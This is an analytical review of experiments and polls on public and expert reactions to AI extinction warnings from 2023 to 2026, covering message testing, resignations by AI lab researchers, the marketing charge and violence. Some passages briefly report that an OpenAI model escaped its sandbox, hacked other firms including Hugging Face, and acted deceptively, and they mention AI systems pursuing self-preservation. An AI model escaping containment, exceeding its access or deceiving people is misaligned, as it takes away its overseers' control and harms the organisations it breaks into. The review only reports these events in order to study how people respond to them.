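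Johanna wrote only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in ways other than emotion, as a commenter from a campaign group pointed out. She also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. Her explanations of why the articles worked rest on correlations between people's emotions and their answers. The comparisons with the control group are more reliable, because people were assigned to groups at random.

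### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics object that extinction warnings alarm people about the wrong thing. They argue that someone who worries about a future superintelligence will pay less attention to biased hiring software or fake news.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for this side effect in three online experiments. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part. Some saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about its benefits.

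The extinction headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Even after reading about extinction, people remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. With samples this large, the experiments would probably have detected a substantial drop in concern about present harms. If each experiment had about 3,300 people in four equal groups, it could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.14.

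The result applies to individuals answering a questionnaire, who can worry about two things at once. A legislative committee with one afternoon for a hearing on AI can't cover both as easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

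Headlines are also a mild treatment. Experiments that use them test the effect of scrolling past a warning. Headlines don't ask the reader to accept a ban or a pause, so they could provoke little reactance.

### Ranking messages against each other

If people worry more about present harms, campaigners might recruit more supporters by talking about those harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the AI risk campaign group Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

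The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scores well if people often pick it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more likely to be judged least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

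The ranking is precise, because each message appeared about 3,500 times. But it can't show a boomerang effect, because there was no control group that saw no messages. Forced choices measure only which messages people prefer to others, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each theme might add to the share of people who sign a petition, compared with seeing no message.

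| Theme | If every theme helps | If extinction backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +9 | +4 |
| Children | +8 | +3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | +6 | +1 |
| Inequality | +5 | 0 |
| Mental health | +4 | −1 |
| Existential risk | +3 | −2 |

The gaps between the themes are the same in both columns, so people choosing between messages would rank them the same way. In one column the extinction message is a useful but weaker appeal, and in the other the campaign would do better to say nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Johanna's. Her fear article did better than no article, and their extinction messages did worse than messages about jobs.

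Each theme's score also rests on only three messages. One mental health message, in which a user complained that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the whole theme. Without it, mental health averaged about zero. An awkward sentence or two could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way. Participants also judged what would make them act, and their actual behavior, such as signing petitions, was not measured.

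Jobs scored highest, but that may not lead to political action either. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. The first is terror management theory, though they concede that they have no direct evidence that it applies to warnings about AI. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so fast AI progress feels unrealistic to them. The third is that people engage more readily with information that relates to their own lives. This last explanation has the best support in research on fear appeals, where messages worked better if they stressed the reader's own risk.

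They use the same idea to explain why nuclear war was different. They argue that in 1983 millions of people could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of an AI catastrophe.

They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to audits, testing and liability rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. They admit that such campaigns could instead lead only to measures like parental controls for chatbots. The ranking doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because it measured which message people found compelling, not which laws they wanted afterwards.

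### Warnings without a comparison group

Several studies measured people's views before and after a warning but had no control group. The earliest is Alexia Georgiadis's 2023 research, described in the *Paper Summary* of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video, such as an Elon Musk video or a short explainer from Vox. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women's estimates rose more than men's.

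She also reported that, on average, 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. This figure can't reveal a boomerang, because she counted both no change and a fall as "no effect". It can also make a useless message look successful. Suppose a video changes nobody's mind, but a quarter of viewers answer carelessly and rank AI higher the second time, while another quarter rank it lower. This method would count the video as raising awareness in 25% of viewers. The average estimate avoids this problem because falls cancel rises, but viewers could easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for.

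Wilson, who also argues for informing the public, reports that 52% of people in a pilot study became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. These categories suggest that participants judged their own change of mind, and people who have just read an alarming article may overstate it out of politeness.

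*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer test from researchers with no obvious stake. It found that describing AI in human terms had little or no effect on people's views of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They analysed 97 people who had passed a reading test.

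Those readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this result, meaning the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Readers also became less confident that safety testing can prevent harm (a Bayes factor of 37). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not shift. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to an extinction warning, that humans might lose control of AI.

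The loss of confidence in testing is a fall in response efficacy, much like the one that Schofield and Pavelchak found after *The Day After*. It could make people give up or want stronger measures than testing. But it may be partly an artefact, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question on AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

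They could have checked this, because they randomly assigned people to the Doomsday packet or one of four neutral packets and asked all five groups the same questions. But for the Doomsday readers, they report only how answers changed from before reading to after.

### An evening at Harvard

The study with the fullest warning is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), whose two authors were also the two people on stage. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions.

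About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, choosing from seven ranges. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Respondents also became somewhat more confident in their answers, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

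| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense because the arguments were new to people who had heard little about the subject and familiar to the others. The experts' fall comes from only two people, so it means very little.

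The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and its starting estimate was ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. People who reject such warnings would mostly have stayed at home. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to an answer given after the talk. Some may have been in a hurry, but if others left because the talk annoyed them, the study lost the people most likely to show a boomerang effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, and add that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates after the talk, even anonymously.

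The question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention, so the answers can't measure fatalism. Measuring it would require asking for a second estimate, this time assuming that governments did intervene.

### Experts and counterarguments

AI researchers are a harder audience than the public, because they have more of their own reasons to agree or disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 of them and got 111 responses. He randomly assigned each to one of four readings. The first was a piece on the difficulty of controlling AI by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The second was Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, and the third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article on blocking malicious uses of AI,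 served as the comparison because it did not mention extinction.

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers shifted slightly towards more concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

Field suggests that people with settled worldviews may be defensive and find it hard to update, but the data can't establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.85 or more. Asking the same people twice makes the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect as large as the average fear appeal's. Experts might also have kept their views because a short reading told them nothing new.

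The experts' written comments are more informative about how warnings fail. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trend lines from past progress into the future. A psychologist could score the remark about drama as source derogation, but the objection to trend lines is an ordinary scientific one, and a campaigner who dismissed it as defensiveness would learn nothing from it. Experts found Russell's text the most convincing of the four. Field thinks texts backed by expertise were better received than alarming scenarios, though the difference was not statistically significant.

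Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research worried less. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (r = −0.23). He takes this as a reason to teach the concepts, but researchers who think the danger is remote also have less reason to read about it.

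People can also hear objections to these warnings. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, describes a test on about 570 people by AI Impacts, a research group. When people read arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. The counterarguments may have caused the decreases, so they are not necessarily a boomerang effect. Estimates also differed depending on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so comparisons between studies that asked the question differently are unreliable, including any comparison of the rises at Harvard and in the Observatory's surveys.

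### Company heads and a real incident

Warnings from the people who build AI are odd because the speakers know the technology well but are also selling it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, is relevant to how audiences react to these warnings. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script.

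The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that risks the July groups had seen as conjecture seemed real to the August groups, and that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect.

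The finding fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people have nothing in their experience to compare with extinction by AI. It also suggests that conservatives in July may have doubted the speakers or their evidence more than they resented being frightened, since the August script was at least as frightening and worked better.

But Engagious had no control group and does not report how many people took part. In the August script, the company also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that it is dehumanizing. People might have reacted better to that script even without the incident. A proper test would randomly assign people to the story or the company heads and keep the rest of the script the same.

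In July, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some of the liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. These are doubts about collective efficacy, and a more frightening script would not address them.

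### Denial, fatalism, reactance and trust

Nearly all these researchers measured whether a warning made people more worried about AI or more willing to act, but few measured the reactions it might provoke instead. In the table, "no" means the researchers did not report measuring those reactions.

| Study | Denial | Fatalism | Reactance | Trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Share calling the risk extremely low | Partly: belief that regulation would work | No | Credibility of the article |
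| Hoes and Gilardi | Partly: concern about catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Partly: average risk estimate | No | No | Trust in types of media, not in the speaker |
| Hou and colleagues | Partly: views on losing control of AI | Partly: belief that testing works | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Partly: estimates that fell | No | No | No |
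| Field | Belief that the risk is overstated | No | Written comments only | How convincing the text was |
| Engagious | Remarks only | Remarks only | Remarks only | Reactions to company heads |

Even the entries under denial may not measure denial, because people can judge the risk to be low after careful thought. No researcher in the table reported using the standard scales for anger or for a threat to freedom, or testing whether people who disliked one warning trusted the same speaker less the next time.

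Advocates helped to produce much of this evidence, which affected what they chose to measure. Soares wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and the Existential Risk Observatory exists to raise awareness. Field held an AI safety fellowship when he did his survey, and Lightspeed Grants helped to pay for Johanna's participants. Engagious presents its results as a guide to winning support for safety rules. A campaigner testing a talk naturally asks whether people became more worried, and may not think to ask whether they became angrier with the speaker.

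The bias doesn't always favour extinction warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks and still advise against leading with them, although their test also supports the strategy they were already recommending. Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues, have no evident stake, and they too found that alarming texts made people more concerned or more negative about AI, so that finding doesn't depend on the advocates' studies.

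## Public reaction to AI extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026

Most experiments on AI warnings end when people finish a questionnaire, but real warnings reach people over several years and compete with other news. Pollsters have tracked American opinion through several such warnings since 2023. Liberals have become much more worried that AI will end humanity, but conservatives have not, and voters in both parties still care far more about the economy than about AI. Pollsters have asked much less often whether people feel hopeless or resent those who warn them.

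### From one sentence to a resignation

In March 2023, Elon Musk and other technologists signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several AI companies signed it. Like *The Day After*, the statement warned of a danger without specifying what anyone should do about it.

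The warnings of September 2026 came from less senior people. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that philosophers and computer scientists had been saying similar things for years.

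This time far more people noticed. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by the Hindustan Times, posts by Coxon and a colleague got hundreds of millions of views. Traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard had moved some of his audience, sold more books in a day than he usually sold in a week. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit that relies mainly on grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000.

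Page views show that many people looked for information about a terrifying threat, although Witte's model predicts that people who feel helpless will avoid the subject. But page views count only the people who looked, and others may have turned off the news.

It is hard to say why Coxon's posts had an effect when other warnings had not. The director of a documentary on the same subject, released in March, was disappointed by its impact. Ball suggests that the posts were a final straw after growing unease about AI. Coxon had also given up his job, which made him harder to dismiss as a salesman. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and an executive at a cybersecurity company told the *Journal* that the posts and the break-in had together changed what his customers expected.

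### Did people become more worried?

Pollsters often change their questions, so only a few figures can be compared over time. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has repeated the question since. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording. Three other series are about AI in general: Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

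| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, all adults | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
| The same, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| The same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
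| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Concern about extinction fell in the 18 months after the open letter and the statement. The 3-point drop during 2023 is barely larger than chance would produce, but the 10-point drop by late 2024 is too large to be chance. The decline doesn't show that the statement reassured anyone or provoked a boomerang, because YouGov took its first reading days after the letter, when the subject was fresh, and people may have stopped thinking about it since.

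The later rise in worry was concentrated among liberals. The table gives the figures by ideology from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals went from being 3 points less likely than conservatives to worry to being 17 points more likely.

Coxon's warning can't explain all of this, because opinion had divided before he resigned. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the average doesn't show the change. A likely explanation is the change of president in between. If Democrats now associate AI with Trump and the executives around him, they would trust it less whether or not anyone mentioned extinction.

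Quinnipiac's question is the only one in the table known to have been asked both shortly before and shortly after the September warnings, and the answers hardly changed. This is good evidence that the warnings didn't transform people's general view of AI, though someone could become more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to be useful at work.

Comparing answers to different poll questions can mislead. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI. In September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 7-point difference does not show that concern fell, because the first question covers every worry about AI and the second only the most extreme.

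Other polls after the warnings also found widespread worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% took that view in an AP-NORC poll. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

### The missing comparison group

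Nobody can know what Americans would have thought in late September if Coxon had kept quiet, because the warnings reached the whole country at once, as *The Day After* had, and Americans had other reasons to worry about AI. According to Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half to about two-thirds in a year. People who come to dislike AI because of electricity bills or layoffs may also become more ready to believe that it could kill everyone.

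The flat figure among conservatives is just as hard to interpret. The warnings may have had no effect on them, or may have prevented a fall in concern. Republicans' confidence in AI was rising at the time, so without the warnings conservatives' concern might have dropped from 45% to 35%. Some conservatives may also have become more worried while others reacted against the warnings, so that the two effects cancelled out.

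Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who hadn't wouldn't solve the problem, just as comparing viewers of *The Day After* with non-viewers didn't. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were already concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all respondents.

A continuous daily survey would have been more useful. Researchers could have compared people interviewed the day before Coxon's post with similar people interviewed two days after it, much as pollsters did on the evening of the 1983 film. This would have isolated the reaction in the first few days, but not shown whether it lasted.

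### Worry without priority

In early summer 2026, many voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but few considered AI a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten did not choose AI.

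A respondent who can choose only two issues and picks the cost of living and healthcare may still care about AI but have more urgent expenses. Jain and his colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Fatalistic respondents would give the same answers, since they would see little point in ranking an issue highly if they thought no politician could do anything about it.

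After the September warnings, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) ranked AI eleventh of 16 issues. In the survey, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. This does not show that salience rose from 6% to 44%, because Pew's respondents could call any number of issues very important. On the eve of the elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) still reported the economy well ahead of AI.

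A party gap had also appeared on AI, which was very important to 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters. The gap was much smaller than on environment and climate policy, which was very important to 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters, but anyone who wants conservative support for a treaty has reason to watch the gap on AI.

Data centres arouse stronger feelings. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked them. Republicans also disliked such leaders by three to one. A data centre can affect residents' electricity bills and water supply, and residents can sometimes stop one, so it combines a personal threat with a remedy that looks achievable. People anxious about extinction may find an outlet in these local fights, but blocking a building in one town doesn't stop a company from training the same model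 elsewhere.

### What people wanted governments to do

Support for AI safety rules was very high after the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. No earlier poll asked the same question, so the result can't show whether support had risen. Support was already high in August, when 59% of respondents to a Rutgers poll wanted strict regulation and 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

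Support for a pause depended heavily on the question:

- In April 2023, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned that a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one.
- In mid-September 2026, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continuing, in a POLITICO survey of 2,064 adults reported by The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).
- Later that month Quinnipiac offered four options. Stopping until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated got 30%, and slowing down got 47%.

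These results don't show that support fell from 69% to 30%, because the questions differed. The 2023 question cited the authority of the signatories, and Quinnipiac's included a milder option that the other two lacked. Some of the 47% who chose that option would surely have chosen a pause if the only alternative had been to carry on.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) helps explain why most people preferred to slow down. Most Americans in its survey worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. Many also expected medical and scientific discoveries, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. These views are consistent and don't imply denial. People who hold them want to reduce the danger without giving up the benefits or losing the race, so a campaigner who asks for a complete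 stop has to address both concerns.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Soon after the statement came out, researchers asked Americans whether they agreed with it; 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. They then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
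|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable enough | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was that other threats deserved more attention, such as climate change or the pandemics and nuclear war that the statement had compared with AI. Some people who raised this objection might still have supported rules for AI. Only about 7% of everyone surveyed (23% of 31%) said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and some of them also said they worried about its other effects.

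Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half objected that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and had only a few hundred answers, so it needs repeating. If the difference is real, a statement that ranked AI alongside fewer other problems, or didn't rank it at all, might have put off fewer young people.

The answer "not yet" is closer to a defence. Many respondents saw no reason to worry about extinction from AI because AI could not cause it in 2023. That inference fails if AI improves quickly or if safety rules take years to write. Stronger evidence of AI progress might persuade these people, but it would not persuade someone who thinks climate change is worse.

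Distrust of the signatories was not among the main reasons people gave. Some supporters of the cause suspected that Americans were put off because so many of those warning about AI were, in one commenter's words, "nerdy white men". There was little sign of this in the surveys, since women were more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone who disliked the speakers might have said that pandemics were more important.

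### Hopelessness and inevitability

The share of people who say AI is likely to destroy humanity depends a great deal on how pollsters ask. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that it was likely. In an earlier YouGov poll that listed nine possible causes of extinction, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three likeliest causes, between 9% and 16% included AI. In a 2023 American survey that set a time limit, 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty.

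The headline finding of POLITICO's September poll was that 63% of respondents believed AI could destroy humanity. The 63% included 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. People in the last group probably expected humanity to survive.

Even the 17% aren't necessarily fatalists, since some may think a change of course would prevent the catastrophe. POLITICO asked the same people about a pause, so a first check would be how many of the 17% wanted one.

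The closest thing to a measure of hopelessness is a poll question about whether the federal government can regulate AI properly. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 39% of voters in a 2023 Fox News poll were confident that it could, and 36% in January 2026. RealClearPolling presents this as growing doubt, but if each poll questioned about 1,000 voters, a 3-point difference could easily be chance. Most voters doubted the main remedy both before and after three years of warnings. Witte's model would predict a good deal of fear control among them.

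Large majorities want AI safety standards, but most voters doubt that the government can regulate AI. People who hold both views may vote for a candidate who promises rules but see no reason to volunteer for the campaign.

Politicians have their own version of fatalism, the belief that advanced AI is inevitable because a rival will build it if they don't. Trump has argued that reining in AI would only help China, and Salon quotes him saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". Ball thinks the industry encourages this belief by treating technical progress as if it were a law of nature. The belief matters more in legislators than in voters because legislators can make it come true. If enough governments assume the others won't stop, none will try to negotiate.

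Other legislators called for limits on AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who had already introduced bills on AI oversight, said after the September warnings that the country had "better have some rules of the road". Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and appeared at the same Washington forum as Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. The reactions of a few outspoken politicians don't show how many of their quieter colleagues think the matter is beyond their control.

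### The marketing charge

Hostility to the people who gave the warnings took several, partly contradictory forms. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a company seeking a trillion-dollar flotation benefits if investors think its product could end civilisation, because they will assume that anything so powerful can also handle office email. He thinks the warnings can be true and still work as advertising, "intentional or not", and he does not claim that they are insincere.

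Ball makes a related argument that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that journalists therefore accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's claims with hardly any questions. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru told *Wired* that the story of a "machine god" is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate change and bosses who use AI as an excuse to fire workers. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in individual readers, though they couldn't test for it in newsrooms or legislatures.

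Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry made nearly the opposite accusation, suggesting that nonprofits concerned with AI risk had coordinated Coxon's exit and amplified his posts to win favourable regulation. Trump has called the AI apocalypse a "hoax".

Coxon had anticipated the first charge, writing when he resigned, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told the *Journal* that he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He also said that nobody could have manufactured such a response. That last claim is weak, since a coordinated post can still go viral by luck. Anthropic has said that its safety and policy work is genuine and the risks are real, but it would presumably say so whether or not the charge were true.

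The marketing charge fits some speakers better than others. The head of a company that is about to sell shares has an obvious interest in sounding powerful. But Coxon had left the company, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. It is also unclear whether the warnings help sales, since the *Journal* reported that executives had begun to wonder whether frightened employees would use AI at all. A speaker's motives also don't settle whether the danger is real. Dismissing a warning because of the speaker's motives is source derogation in the sense used earlier, though several of the critics also dispute the claim itself. *Salon* argues that there is no hard evidence that language models will develop into anything godlike.

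The word "doomer" serves a similar purpose with less argument. It covers both people who think catastrophe is certain and people who campaign because they think they can prevent it. Serazio counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those guilty of "doomsday handwringing", though Amodei had called for a sober and fact-based discussion of the risks earlier in the year.

How much of the public shares these suspicions is unknown. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but respondents weren't asked whether they thought the warnings were exaggerated. People who distrust these executives may conclude that they are hyping their products, or that reckless people are building something dangerous. Since 73% were also concerned about human survival, at least 47% of adults must have been both distrustful and concerned, so their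 distrust had not led them to deny the danger.

People who pass on a warning can also be ridiculed for it. A counsellor in Detroit who sent a clip of Coxon's interview to her group chats told the *Journal* that a few friends agreed, while others thought of her as "the weird friend". Such reactions wouldn't appear in an opinion poll, but they could stop people from raising the subject again.

### Warnings and violence

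In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had earlier said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams argues that apocalyptic language makes extreme acts seem justified, and compares the case with those of Islamic State and the Unabomber, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years with the aim of destroying modern technology.

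This was hostility to people who build AI rather than to people who warn about it, although Altman has done both. It is also only one case, and the suspect's stated belief makes a link with the warnings plausible but doesn't establish that they caused the attack or that he would otherwise have been peaceful. If POLITICO's 17% is roughly right, some 45 million American adults think it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so the belief is a very poor predictor of violence. Even so, a warning heard by hundreds of millions of people will reach a few who are already dangerous, and a tiny effect on each listener could still matter.

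Abrams wants companies to describe the risks in factual terms, not hide them. That is reasonable advice, but a factual account will still be frightening if the speaker sincerely believes that the chance of extinction is above 10%. Such a speaker can still condemn violence and suggest lawful things that people can do. Suggesting lawful action may matter more if helplessness makes extreme acts attractive, but nobody has tested whether it does.
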